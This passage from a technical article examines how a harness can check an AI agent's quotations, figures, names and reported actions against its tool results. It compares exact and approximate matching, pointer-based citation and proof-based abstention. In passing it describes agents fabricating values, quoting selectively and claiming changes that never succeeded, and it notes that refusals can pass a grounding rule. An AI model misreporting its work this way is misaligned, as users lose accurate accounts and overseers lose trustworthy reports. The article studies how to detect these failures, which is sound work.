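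When the same text occurs more than once in a source, LangExtract assumes that the model listed its extractions in source order, so it matches the second "Ahab" in the list to the second "Ahab" in the text. This works for a program that goes through a document from start to finish, but an agent's report usually rearranges its material, so order is a poor guide to which occurrence a quotation came from.

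### Where to search

To verify a quotation, the harness should search only the result it cites, as Vaquill does. A match elsewhere shows that the words are genuine but the citation is wrong. If the agent cites a company's announcement for a sentence that came from an anonymous forum post, the reader will trust the sentence too much. If the quotation isn't in the cited result, searching the others is still useful, because "not in R1, but found in R4" is much easier to repair than "not found".

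Searching the whole record also increases the risk of matching text that didn't come from a source. The record includes each call's arguments, which the model wrote. Excluding the arguments isn't enough, because many tools repeat them in their results. If an agent searches for "the company expects a recovery", the result may begin "No pages found for: the company expects a recovery", and a quotation of the search phrase would then pass the containment check. To prevent this, the harness can mark any exact copy of an argument in the result and ignore matches that fall entirely inside it.

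The model's instructions can also produce misleading matches. LangExtract's package page warns that a model may copy text from the examples in its prompt instead of the document it should read. Searching only the tool results will catch this copying, which a search of the model's entire context would miss.

### Exact and approximate matching

Exact matching sometimes rejects a genuine quotation, for example when a scanned document contains "quarler" and the model has silently corrected it to "quarter". Approximate matching tolerates such differences. A common version counts the edits (characters changed, inserted or deleted) needed to turn one text into the other.

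> similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

One wrong character in a 60-character quotation gives a similarity score of 1 − 1/60, or 98.3%, which passes a 95% threshold. The score is the same whether the wrong character is a letter in "quarter" or a digit in the revenue. The threshold allows three edits in 60 characters, enough to change $4.82 million into $9.17 million.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the formula measures how much of the text changed, regardless of whether the change matters to the reader. To reject a single wrong character in a text of *n* characters, the threshold has to be above 1 − 1/*n*. For 300 characters that means more than 99.67%, and the check then rejects "quarler" too, because it has become an exact match.

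Open-source extraction libraries commonly use approximate matching. Google's *Introducing LangExtract* presents a library that uses an LLM to extract information from a document and then maps each extraction to its position in the document. The *Alignment and Spans* guide describes a version written in the Elixir programming language that follows release 1.6.0 of the original and tries four methods in turn.

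1. It looks for exact matches for the whole list of extractions at once, keeping them in order and without overlaps.
2. For each extraction left over, it looks for the same words in an unbroken run, ignoring case.
3. It looks for the longest run that starts with the extraction's first word. A match gets the status "lesser".
4. It reduces words to their stems and looks for a passage that contains at least 75% of them in order. At least a third of the words in the passage must match. A match gets the status "fuzzy".

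Under these rules, the false quotation with "$4.92 million" gets the status "lesser", and the returned passage stops before the wrong figure. If a developer turns off the third method, the status becomes "fuzzy" because seven of the quotation's eight words match. The synonym swap from Liu and colleagues would also exceed the 75% threshold, because eight of its ten words are in the original once the brackets in "[T]he" are removed.

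LangExtract's package page advises developers to keep only the extractions that have a position. If the original library works as the Elixir guide describes, this removes text that the model invented outright but keeps both of these misquotations. The guide recommends comparing the passage with the source again wherever the wording has to be exact. A developer who uses such a library to check quotations should accept only the status "exact", which still ignores differences in case.

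Other versions have similar settings. LeXtract, also written for Elixir, accepts matches with a Jaro similarity of 0.85 or higher by default. This measure counts the characters that two strings share in roughly the same places. It gives "$4.82 million" and "$4.92 million" a score of 0.95, even though the strings contain little besides the number. langextract-rust lets the developer set a minimum overlap for approximate matches.

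These choices suit the libraries' main purpose, which is to show a person where an extraction came from. Someone who sees the highlighted sentence can notice that the figure is different. But errors can get through when software accepts an extraction just because it has a highlight.

Approximate scores can also cause errors later in a system. Vaquill checks quotations exactly but uses an approximate score to decide which other claims a model should judge. Its published code skips the model if the score is nearly perfect, and only afterwards tests whether the claim contains a digit. Unless "nearly perfect" means identical, a long sentence that changes a cap of 12 million to 1.2 million could bypass the model, which is meant to catch such errors. Testing for digits first would fix this.

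### A rule for damaged text

Differences in layout are few and known, so a harness can remove them by normalising the text and then require an exact match. This is enough for most web pages, files and databases. Scanned or transcribed documents are harder because nobody can list in advance every way a scanner might misread a word. If the exact match fails on one of these, the harness can try again by comparing the texts word by word.

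1. Both texts must have the same number of words in the same order.
2. Any word that contains a digit must match exactly. So must capitalised words, which are often names.
3. If either text has a word such as "not", "no", "never", "without", "unless", "only", "may" or "must", the other must have it in the same place.
4. Any other word may differ by one letter, but only if the source's version is not in a dictionary.
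5. A match of this kind gets the label "approximate", and the harness keeps the source's spelling beside the quotation.

The dictionary in step 4 separates repairs of damaged text from changes of meaning. "Quarler" is not a word, so the model probably repaired it. "Fall" and "fail" also differ by one letter, but both are words, so the rule rejects a change from one to the other. The table compares this rule with the other two methods for a quotation of about 100 characters.

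| Change from the source | Exact match after normalising | 95% similarity | Word-by-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curly apostrophe made straight | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "$4.82" becomes "$4.92" | Fails | Passes (99%) | Fails |
| "not" inserted | Fails | Passes (96%) | Fails |
| "increased" becomes "decreased" | Fails | Passes (98%) | Fails |
| "quarler" corrected to "quarter" | Fails | Passes (99%) | Passes as approximate |

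The rule still rejects some quotations that aren't fabricated. For example, if a scanner reads $4.82 as "$4.B2" and the model changes the B back to an 8, the quotation fails. It should fail because the 8 is a guess, and a person can check it against the original image.

Approximate matching is safer when it is used only to explain a failed exact search. The harness can find the closest passage and report the difference, such as "the quotation has 4.92, the source has 4.82". The quotation still fails the check, but the model or a developer can see what to correct.

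### GopherCite and the limits of a genuine quotation

Separating the search for a quotation from the judgement of its meaning goes back at least to GopherCite, DeepMind's question-answering system. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter model to answer questions from web pages and add a supporting quotation in a fixed format. They described the task as having two parts, "one mechanical and one human".

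When the model wrote a quotation, the software allowed only text that occurred in the source. Without this restriction, a lightly trained version of the model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. People judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it.

Some of the study's comparisons show how little the mechanical check can establish. Menick and colleagues paired correct answers to a set of questions about Wikipedia articles with different passages from the right article.

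| Text shown with the correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence most similar in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| The paragraph chosen by a human annotator | 83.5% |

All of these texts would pass a containment check. GopherCite's best result on the same questions was 80%, close to the human annotators' result. On questions that needed longer explanations, it reached 67%.

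Later systems kept the division but changed how they carry out each part. Restricting a model as it writes requires control over how it chooses each word, and developers who use a commercial model through an API often don't have that control. Wang's species pipeline and Vaquill's software therefore check quotations after the model has written them. Vaquill also uses a second model instead of a person for many of the judgements of meaning. In another approach, the model points to a passage and code copies it, so the model can't alter the text.

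None of these methods stops an agent from quoting selectively. An agent can make the third quarter look good by quoting claim (a) exactly and stopping before "down 3%". Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. There the missing context is in other documents, so no check of the cited result can reveal it. They suggest using a second agent to search for quotations that count against the claim.

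Context can also change what a sentence means. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reported the company's slogan. It also said firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and supported this with a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported. Across all the trick questions, people rated 59.3% of answers as plausible and supported, but only 22.2% as truthful and informative.

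A source may even quote a statement in order to deny it. GopherCite cited an article titled "Do We Really Use Only 10 Percent of Our Brain?" and correctly answered that we use all of it. But an agent could take the words "we really use only 10 percent of our brain" from that title and present them as the article's finding. A check that ignores capitalization would find an exact match that begins and ends at word boundaries.

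The harness can use the positions that the algorithm returns to extend the match to the full sentence and look at the words that the agent left out. In this case it would find "Do" at the beginning and a question mark at the end. It can also look for negations, conditions such as "if the merger fails", and words such as "myth" or "allegedly". Any of these signs is a good reason to send the quotation to the support check with several sentences on each side, but they aren't reliable enough to justify rejecting it.

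The source may also be wrong. Wang read 100 of the extracted species records and judged that the quotation supported the value in all of them. But another LLM had written the source descriptions, and Wang did not check them against the scientific literature.

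## Having the model point to passages instead of copying them

If the model doesn't copy text, its quotations don't need to be checked for copying errors. The harness numbers the passages in each tool result, the model writes the number of the passage to quote, and code inserts that passage from the evidence record. An identifier or character range used in place of the text is called a pointer.

Suppose the announcement in R1 had two more sentences. The harness would split it up and put this in the context:

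```
Result R1: results announcement

[R1.1] Revenue for the third quarter was $4.82 million,
       down 3% from $4.97 million a year earlier.
[R1.2] Revenue for the first nine months was $14.31 million.
[R1.3] The company will publish its annual results in February.

To quote a passage, write its identifier in braces, such as {R1.3}.
Do not copy the passage itself.
```

Asked about the third quarter, the model writes:

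```
Revenue fell slightly in the third quarter. {R1.1}
```

Code looks up R1.1 and replaces the pointer, so the user sees:

> Revenue fell slightly in the third quarter.
>
> "Revenue for the third quarter was $4.82 million, down 3% from $4.97 million a year earlier." (Results announcement, fetched at 10:02)

The model never typed "$4.82 million", so it can't have mistyped the figure. It also can't end the quotation before "down 3%", because R1.1 is a whole sentence. If it invents a pointer such as {R1.7}, the lookup fails.

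The model can still point to the wrong passage, and this mistake can be harder to detect than a copying error. A miscopied digit fails the containment check, but if the model writes {R1.2} instead of {R1.1}, the lookup succeeds and the user sees the nine-month revenue under a sentence about the third quarter. Pointing to passages also doesn't prevent errors in the model's own sentences. It could write "Revenue grew 3%" above an accurate quotation that contradicts it.

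The code should take the passage from the evidence record rather than the live page, because a new sentence at the top of the live page would shift every passage number by one. The harness also has to escape any page text that looks like one of its own identifiers. Otherwise, a page containing "[R1.1]" could confuse the model about which passage has that label.

### Deterministic quoting

Matt Yeung and two colleagues at Invetech, a medical device design company, gave an early description of this method, which they called "deterministic quoting". Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, dates their description to April 2024. GopherCite had guaranteed exact quotations two years earlier, but only by restricting which words the model could generate. Yeung's method needs only a prompt and a database lookup, so it also works with commercial models.

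The software splits documents into sections of about a paragraph and gives each one a unique title. The model is prompted to quote whole sections with their titles. Code then replaces the model's copy of the text with the stored section that has the same title, which the user sees in a blue box. If no section has that title, the quotation is invalid.

In this basic version, the model still writes out a copy that nobody reads. Comparing that copy with the stored text would reveal mistakes such as a paragraph about one drug copied under the title of a section about another.

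Invetech compared the method with an ordinary document-search system on 60 private test cases. No text in the blue boxes was misquoted, as the design guarantees. The quotation or data was relevant in 92% of cases, compared with 90% for the ordinary system. Hallucinations outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven cases to one. Invetech calls the results preliminary.

### Anthropic's Citations feature

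In January 2025 Anthropic added a feature to the API for its Claude models that lets them point to source passages. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer sends documents with the feature switched on, and the model uses an internal format to mark the passages its claims are based on. Code then converts each mark into the cited text and its position. The unit of text cited and the form of its position depend on the type of document.

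| Document | Smallest passage the model can cite | Position returned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | A sentence | Character range |
| PDF | A sentence | Page range |
| Custom content | A block chosen by the developer | Block range |

If the harness sent the original one-sentence R1 as plain text, a citation of it would have the positions 0 and 91. If it sent a PDF, the software would receive the sentence with only a page number, so it would have to search the page to highlight the words.

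The feature doesn't guarantee that every claim has a citation, and a prompt that asks only for JSON may produce few or none. To extract data, Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, such as "revenue: $4.82 million", and parsing the lines in code. The code must then check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because either may be missing.

The model can't cite images or scanned PDFs with no extractable text. A harness could run text recognition on a scan and send the output as plain text, but quotations would then include any recognition errors. The model also can't cite a document's title or the separate field for background information.

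Anthropic's documentation describes the results as the exact passages that support each claim. Code can guarantee that the passages are exact, but whether they support the claim depends on which ones the model chooses. Soon after the launch, *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose passages in five sets of tasks on long documents, with GPT-4o grading the citations. Averaged over the five sets, precision (the share of cited passages that supported their statement) was 94.6%, and recall (how fully the cited passages supported each statement) was 73.6%. The model seldom cited an irrelevant passage, but its citations often did not support the whole statement. Newer models may do better.

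Chuang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to choose passages. They scored each candidate citation with a formula:

> score = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

P is the model's probability of writing the statement. The score is high when the cited sentences are enough to make the statement likely and removing them makes it unlikely. Training on this score, and then picking the best of up to ten candidates, raised the model's F1 from 73.8 to 79.1, compared with 81.3 for Claude. (F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are.) The training required no human-labeled citations. But the score measures how much a passage influences the model, and a passage can influence the model without supporting the statement.

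### Pointing into tool results

An agent's evidence mostly comes from tools. Anthropic's *Search results* describes a format in which the harness returns a tool's output as "search result" blocks, each with a source, a title and a list of text blocks. The model cites whole text blocks, and the citation contains exactly their text. Unlike the document feature, this format doesn't split text into sentences, so the harness has to do it. If the harness returned the three-sentence announcement as one text block, every citation of it would show all three sentences.

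Some of the format's rules affect how a harness keeps its record:

- The citation gives the position of the search result among all those in the request. If the harness later removes old results from the context, the same result gets a different number. The harness should therefore resolve citations immediately, or put its own call identifier in the source field, which comes back with each citation.
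- A tool result that contains a search-result block can't contain any other kind of block. A page fetcher couldn't return citable text and a screenshot in the same result.
- The harness can put a note of its own inside a search result, but the model can then cite it as if it came from the source.
- When a search finds nothing, Anthropic advises returning a plain sentence that says so. The model can't cite that sentence, so the harness has to check claims of absence against the log.

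As of September 2025, Anthropic's *Web search tool* returned encrypted page content and limited each cited text to 150 characters, so a developer who wants a record that code can search should fetch the pages with a separate tool.

OpenAI leaves more of the work to the developer. Its *Citation Formatting* recommends labelling each source in a tool's output with an identifier such as "turn0file0", which the model repeats between special markers. The model can add a range of lines, but OpenAI warns that this is harder for models and suggests citing blocks in most systems. It also advises keeping to the recommended markers because they closely resemble those in the models' training.

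The guide's code for extracting citations from an answer checks only the form of each identifier, so it would accept "turn9file9" even if the agent had made just one tool call. The developer still has to look up each identifier and fetch the passage.

### Answering only in extracts

With all these methods, the model still writes most of the answer. With VerbatimRAG, open-source software from KR Labs, the model writes much less. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes an early version that answered doctors' questions from patients' records. An extractor selects the relevant sentences, an LLM writes a template with a short introduction, and code fills the template with the selected sentences.

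In a shared test for such systems, it scored 42.0% overall, compared with 30.7% for the organisers' baseline. Annotators had marked 48.1% of the sentences it cited as essential, and it cited 56.8% of all the essential sentences.

The template can mislead even when every quoted sentence is genuine. One published answer begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and lists three sentences from the record. Only the first, which mentions a ruptured aneurysm, gives a reason for surgery. The second describes the operation, and the third says that the wound is healing well. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates can introduce errors and recommend checking them.

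The test also limited answers to 75 words, so an LLM often had to shorten the extracts, which were then no longer verbatim.

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) later applied VerbatimRAG to the ACL Anthology, a library of more than 120,000 papers on language processing. To test how well different extractors choose text, they generated search queries with an LLM, retrieved five paper sections for each of 20 queries, and marked the words that best answered the query. Of the 100 sections, 47 contained relevant text.

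Their own extractor is a classifier with 150 million parameters. A larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, labelled its training examples. The classifier reads the query and the section and decides whether each token belongs in the answer. Code then cuts out the selected text, dropping fragments under 10 characters and joining pieces at most 20 characters apart. The table compares the marked words with the words each extractor chose.

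| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim classifier | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, asked for whole passages | 39.4% | 57.4% | 46.7% |
| Mistral Small, asked for whole passages | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |
| Zilliz Semantic Highlight | 47.0% | 22.1% | 30.1% |

The classifier did better than Mistral, the model that had labelled its training data, partly because it more often selected nothing. It selected no text in 60 of the 100 sections, compared with 35 for Mistral. That makes it a good filter for irrelevant search results, but it missed more than half of the words the annotators wanted. A user who needs every relevant passage might prefer Mistral and accept the extra text.

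The benchmark is so small that another 20 queries could easily change the ranking of the top few extractors. The same people built the system and marked the answers, and they didn't measure how often annotators agreed, although choosing the best words in a technical paper is partly a matter of taste.

The classifier and Zilliz Semantic Highlight both point to stretches of the section without writing them out. Recski and colleagues instead prompted the LLMs to copy exact text, so a harness that uses an LLM as the extractor still needs a containment check. The classifier, however, can select part of a sentence, so it could choose "Revenue for the third quarter was $4.82 million" and leave out the fall.

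Extracts also limit what an answer can contain. Claim (c), that revenue fell by $150,000, appears nowhere in R1, so a system that only extracts would show both revenue figures and leave the subtraction to the user. Such a system can't compare two companies in one sentence unless a source has already done so. Extracts from several documents also read awkwardly together, and a sentence that begins "This method" makes little sense without the one before it. Recski and colleagues did not measure fluency, so we don't know how much less fluent extracted answers are.

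### Choosing between copying and pointing

| | Copying | Pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model writes | Every quoted word | A short identifier |
| Text the harness adds | None | An identifier for every passage |
| Smallest quotation | Any phrase | One numbered passage |
| Streaming | Hold each quotation until it passes the check | Replace each pointer when it is complete |
| Other languages | Normalisation must suit the script | Sentence splitting must suit the script |
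| Control of the context | Not needed, if a record exists | Needed before the model reads the result |

Pointing can use more tokens than copying. At about four characters per token, copying R1.1 takes 23 tokens, and a pointer might take five. But numbering a page of 500 sentences could add 2,500 tokens to the context, which the model has to process again at later steps unless the harness uses caching. If the agent quotes the page only once, copying probably uses fewer tokens. Numbering paragraphs instead of sentences adds fewer tokens but makes the quotations longer. With Anthropic's feature, the cited text itself doesn't count towards the tokens a developer pays for.

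When an answer is streamed, meaning shown while the model is still writing it, Anthropic sends each citation as a separate event attached to the current piece of text. This avoids showing unverified quotations, but Willison found that his software would need a redesign to handle it because it was built for models that return a plain stream of text.

Sentence splitting can fail in languages that the developer didn't test. When Chuang and colleagues gave Anthropic's feature Chinese documents, it did not split them properly, and the average citation was about 800 tokens long. They fixed this by splitting the text themselves. The problem may no longer exist, but a developer can check for it by measuring citation length in each language.

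Pointing is better than copying when the developer controls the tools and users need complete, exact passages, as with contracts or medical guidelines. Copying suits short phrases. If an agent has already finished a draft without seeing numbered passages, only copying will work, and it requires a record of the agent's tool results.

A harness can also combine pointing and copying. The model writes a pointer and copies the few words it wants to quote, as in {R1.1: "down 3%"}, and code searches for those words only in R1.1. This allows short quotations without the risk of matching the same phrase elsewhere. It also catches many wrong pointers, since {R1.2: "down 3%"} fails if R1.2 doesn't contain those words.

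## Checking values, names and reported actions

Single values match by accident even more easily than short quotations. On one page of a company's accounts, "3%" could appear as a fall in revenue, a dividend yield and a rate of inflation, so finding it there does very little to confirm the agent's claim. A correct value that the agent calculated, like the $150,000 in claim (c), may not appear in the tool output. To check short values and names, the harness has to compare what they refer to as well as matching the text.

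### Tying each value to a source

Code can find numbers, dates, prices and identifiers in a draft by their form. The surrounding words usually show what a number measures, so the simplest approach is to have the model submit a record for each value along with its prose. Code then searches the prose for values that have no record. The record for claim (b) might look like this.

```
Claim:      Revenue grew 3%.
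Measure:    revenue, third quarter, against a year earlier
Value:      3 percent
Direction:  up
Source:     R1, "down 3% from $4.97 million a year earlier"
```

The harness checks it in five steps.

1. Look up R1 and confirm that the quoted span occurs there. If the result is structured data, the source is a field in a particular row instead.
2. Read the value from the span or field.
3. Convert the draft's value and the source's value to the same unit and format.
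4. Compare them. If the source doesn't contain the value, recompute it from the inputs that the model names.
5. Compare the measure, the period and the direction.

Step 3 needs some care. "4,820" means 4.82 in a German document. A profit margin that goes from 10% to 13% has risen by 3 percentage points, or 30% in relative terms. An amount converted from euros to dollars depends on an exchange rate, which needs its own source and date. The code can round the source's value to as many digits as the draft uses. If the source gives $4.82 million, "$4.8 million" then passes and "$4.9 million" fails.

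The row a value comes from matters because a tool often returns several values of the same kind. Suppose a staff database returns start dates for two new employees, and the agent swaps them in its draft. Both dates appear in the result, so only a check that matches each date to its employee will find the mistake.

### Recomputing derived values

For claim (c), "Revenue fell by $150,000", the model names two inputs from R1 and an operation, subtraction. Code does the subtraction and accepts the amount. It can recompute the percentage in the same way:

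> (4.82 − 4.97) ÷ 4.97 = −3.02%

Given the rounding in R1, the true change lies between −2.8% and −3.2%. "3%" is therefore a fair description, but "3.02%" is more precise than R1 supports.

The model has to name the inputs, because code that tried every combination would accept too many wrong figures. A page with 50 numbers has 1,225 pairs, and adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them gives about 6,000 results. A wrong figure with three significant digits would often match one of those by accident.

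Code should also reject subtractions between amounts in different currencies. Subtractions between amounts for different periods are harder to judge because some are valid. In the longer version of the announcement, for example, subtracting the third quarter's $4.82 million from the nine-month revenue of $14.31 million correctly gives $9.49 million for the first half of the year. The code can flag subtractions across periods for the support check.

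### The direction of a change

Claim (b) fails only because the recomputed change is negative and the direction in the record is "up". R1 exists, the span is genuine, the units agree and both changes have a magnitude of 3. A harness that compares absolute values would pass the claim, so direction needs its own test.

If a source gives a percentage without the two underlying figures, code can check whether the claim and the source describe the same direction, using short lists of words such as "rose", "grew" and "up" for increases and "fell", "declined" and "down" for decreases. These lists can't handle phrases such as "losses narrowed by 3%" or "fell less than forecast", which should go to the support check. Comparisons such as "higher than" and "at least" should be checked the same way as changes.

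Models can get a comparison backwards even after reading the right cells. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, altered real tables to contradict well-known facts, for example by lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa at 4,634. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with tools for reading the tables, followed them on 18 of 20 questions when the changes were small and on 16 of 20 when they were absurd, such as an Italian GDP of $50. Otherwise it gave the real-world answer. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the tables every time when it had the tools, so a stronger model isn't necessarily safer here.

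### Results with many rows

An answer that contains a table may have hundreds of values to check. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* measured how accurately a travel agent already in use presented such values. The study ran 50 queries in each of four conditions, for a total of 200 trials, and compared the output with stored flight data. In three conditions, the model rewrote the flight list as a Markdown table, as JSON, or as JSON that had to fit a schema. In the fourth, code sent the tool's data directly to the user's screen.

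The three rewritten formats scored 0.87 to 0.89 on average, where 1 means every field is correct. Errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows. The schema didn't improve the average because it constrains only the form of a value, and a wrong departure time has the same form as the right one. The direct route necessarily scored 100%, since no model handles the data.

Hoang reports the shortfall as 11–13% of cells corrupted, but the metric gives a table zero if it has the wrong number of rows, so one missing flight makes every cell count as wrong. The figure is therefore not the share of displayed cells that were wrong. The rule is reasonable for travellers, who can't book a flight they never see, but it combines wrong row counts with wrong cell values, which need different repairs.

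In a follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) separates the effects of table size and turn count. Hoang ran 24 conversations several times with Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored 339 turns for each method.

| | Model rewrites the rows | Code delivers the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with every field correct | 45.7% | 92.3% |
| Fields correct, without the zero rule | 82.7% | 98.2% |
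| Turns correct with a table of 5 rows | 83% | 100% |
| Turns correct with a table of 100 rows | 6% | 100% |

The last two rows come from a separate test, where Hoang asked the same question about the first 5 or the first 100 rows of the same data. With code delivery, the model only has to turn the user's request into filter settings. If it gets the settings wrong, the results are real flights that don't match what the user asked for. A harness can look for these mistakes by comparing the settings with the request.

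Hoang also found that the metric compares only the rows it can match, so a table with the right number of rows but one wrong flight could get a perfect score. A harness that checks a rewritten table should compare the set of row identifiers as well as the count. It is usually better to let code deliver the table, as with the pointers described earlier, and check only the sentences the model writes about it.

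### Structured validation of an answer

Gurram built a similar check into a validator that scores finished runs without using a model. The tools were simulators, so code could work out which calls each task required and what they should have returned. A run is correct if it passes four tests.

| Test | What the run must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent ran every required call, in the right order where order matters |
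| Parameters | The arguments that actually ran match the user's request |
| State | The agent made exactly the changes that the task called for |
| Answer | Every required value is present, and every typed value in the answer has a source |

Typed values include temperatures, prices, dates, drugs and product names. The answer test accepts a value that appears in the correct tool output or the user's question. It also accepts unit conversions, temperatures within one degree, and the mean, minimum, maximum or range of a list.

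Each failed run gets a code for the first rule it breaks, which helps a developer find the cause. "Fabricated" means that the agent gives values in its answer although no tool call ran, or claims a change that never succeeded. Other codes cover refusals, missing calls, wrong parameters, wrong changes and wrong values in the answer.

Gurram used the validator to rescore 33,583 runs by 13 agents. An older method, which looked for a few words from a reference text, had scored 306 runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash at 63.4%. The validator scored them at 5.6%. The reference texts described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") instead of containing the answer, so the older method could accept an invented temperature if the answer named the city. Three human annotators who used the same texts disagreed with the validator on 18 runs. The correct tool output supported the validator in 16 of these and the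 annotators in none.

The conversions raised accuracy modestly. Average accuracy on ordinary runs was 46.8%. It fell to 44.1% when Gurram stopped treating different time formats as equal, and to 45.0% without derived values. Accuracy fell because the stricter comparisons rejected correct answers. The drops would probably be larger for financial reports, which contain more arithmetic.

Checking a live agent is harder because the harness isn't given the right call and can compare the answer only with the calls that ran. The validator also checks values for the task as a whole rather than for each person or place, so an answer that swaps two cities' temperatures could pass.

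### Names and identifiers

Names can be checked with a simpler rule, which requires each one to occur somewhere in the tools' output. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a language for writing rules about agent runs, express it as a formula:

> for every entity *e* in the answer, *e* occurs in the tool outputs of the run

Here an entity is an identifier, a file path or a number. The rule was tested on 160 questions about where to find a function or class in 16 public Python repositories. Three models that could list directories and read files answered the questions under two prompts, which gave 1,917 usable runs. With the default prompt, the answers divided as follows.

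| Model | Correct, passes the rule | Correct, fails | Incorrect, passes | Incorrect, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 48.8% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

The two larger models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the rule would have rejected all of those correct answers. Elkoussy and Perez think the models mostly remembered these repositories from training, which is consistent with accuracy falling from 52.0% on popular repositories to 24.0% on obscure ones. A developer asking about a private repository would still want the rule, since the model can't have memorised that code.

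An answer that names nothing passes automatically, so every refusal counts as grounded. When a stricter prompt told the models to use only retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma's answers that were correct and grounded rose from 0% to 3.4%, but the share that were grounded and incorrect rose from 1.6% to 9.7%. Most of the extra grounded answers from the larger models were refusals. Anyone who reports a pass rate for this rule should count refusals separately.

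Elkoussy and Perez also had another model judge whether the tools' output supported each answer. The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the rule 20.9%. With 77.6% agreement, only about 2.5% can have passed both, so more than half of the answers the judge accepted failed the rule. This doesn't fit well with Elkoussy and Perez's suggestion that passing the rule is necessary, though not sufficient, for an answer to be grounded. The judge may have been wrong about some of these answers, but the rule can also reject a good answer because of its form. For example, if one call lists a folder "src" and another lists "utils.py" inside it, the rule can reject an answer that says "src/utils.py".

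### Leaving a field empty

If an extraction schema requires a value for last year's revenue, the model has to enter something even if the announcement doesn't give the figure. So the schema should allow the model to leave the value empty and give a reason.

```
"previous_year_revenue": {
    "value": null,
    "reason": "not_stated",
    "searched": ["R4"]
}
```

Useful reasons for leaving a value empty include "not stated", "several conflicting values", "unreadable" and "source unavailable". Code can check "not stated" and "source unavailable" against the status and coverage fields in the evidence record. The schema should not accept zero or "N/A" in place of an empty value, because a later program may treat zero as a real amount.

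Allowing empty values and requiring sources can reduce invented figures but also cause an agent to miss real ones. Suppose an agent extracts the previous year's revenue from 100 announcements, 80 of which state it. If the field is required, the agent fills in all 100, getting 76 of the 80 stated figures right, misreading four and inventing the other 20. The developer then allows empty values and rejects any figure without a source. The agent now leaves 18 of the 20 unstated figures empty, but it also omits five stated figures that it could have found.

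| | Required field | Empty value allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fields filled (coverage) | 100 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| Correct values | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong values | 24 | 5 |
| Share of filled fields that are correct (precision) | 76% | 93.5% |

The new rule removes 19 wrong values but also four correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. The rule is probably worth using if a person can look up the missing figures.

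Any rule that withholds answers will reduce the number of wrong ones, so a developer should compare it with withholding the same number at random. In the example, emptying 23 fields at random would leave about 59 correct values, compared with 72 under the rule. Gurram made this comparison for the whole monitor, which combined the number rule described earlier with a rule that stopped an agent after repeated tool errors. With GPT-4o-mini, coverage fell to 66.5% of 600 tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random abstention would have lowered that share to 37.1%, so the monitor did only 4.3 percentage points better. When the answers were rescored with the validator, the monitor did worse than random selection. It had abstained on 186 tasks that the validator could score, and the unmonitored agent had answered 100 of them wrongly, while a random selection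 of the same size would have included about 130 wrong answers.

### Requiring a proof

Ren's EG-VAR, a system that answers questions about tables, takes abstention further by withholding any answer it can't prove from tool output. It uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step.

1. A model translates the question into a formal statement with a gap for the answer.
2. The model calls tools to read cells or calculate totals. Ordinary code records each result as a fact that the model can use but not create.
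3. Rules prepared and audited for that table connect its cells to claims about the world, for example that "alabama" in the state column means the state of Alabama.
4. The model proposes an answer and a proof.
5. Lean checks the proof. If it is valid, the system labels the answer "verified". If the model can't produce a valid proof, the system abstains.

If R1 were a table with suitable rules, the model could prove claim (c) by subtraction. It could not prove (b), because $4.82 million is less than $4.97 million, or (d), because the proof would have no facts to start from.

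On 120 table questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 107 correctly from the table alone, 114 with tools, and all 120 with EG-VAR. But in the EG-VAR run the model could skip the first step, translating each question into a formal version, because the pipeline that selected the questions had also written those versions. Ren then had models do the translation themselves.

| Outcome | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
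| Correct | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Ambiguous question | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Error in the benchmark's answer | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Wrong translation | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| No answer | 6.7% | 5.0% |

With Sonnet, the complete system matched the expected answer less often than the same model using ordinary tools (84.2% against 95%). Even if all the ambiguous questions and benchmark errors are counted in its favour, it answered 90% of the questions acceptably, and about 96% of the answers it did give were acceptable. That is a small gain in precision for the work of writing audited rules for every table.

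EG-VAR guarantees that each verified answer follows from recorded tool calls and the audited rules. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the rules or a mistranslated question, which leads to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Ren tested only questions about single tables. Most agents work with web pages and emails, for which nobody has written such rules.

### Drafts and reports of actions

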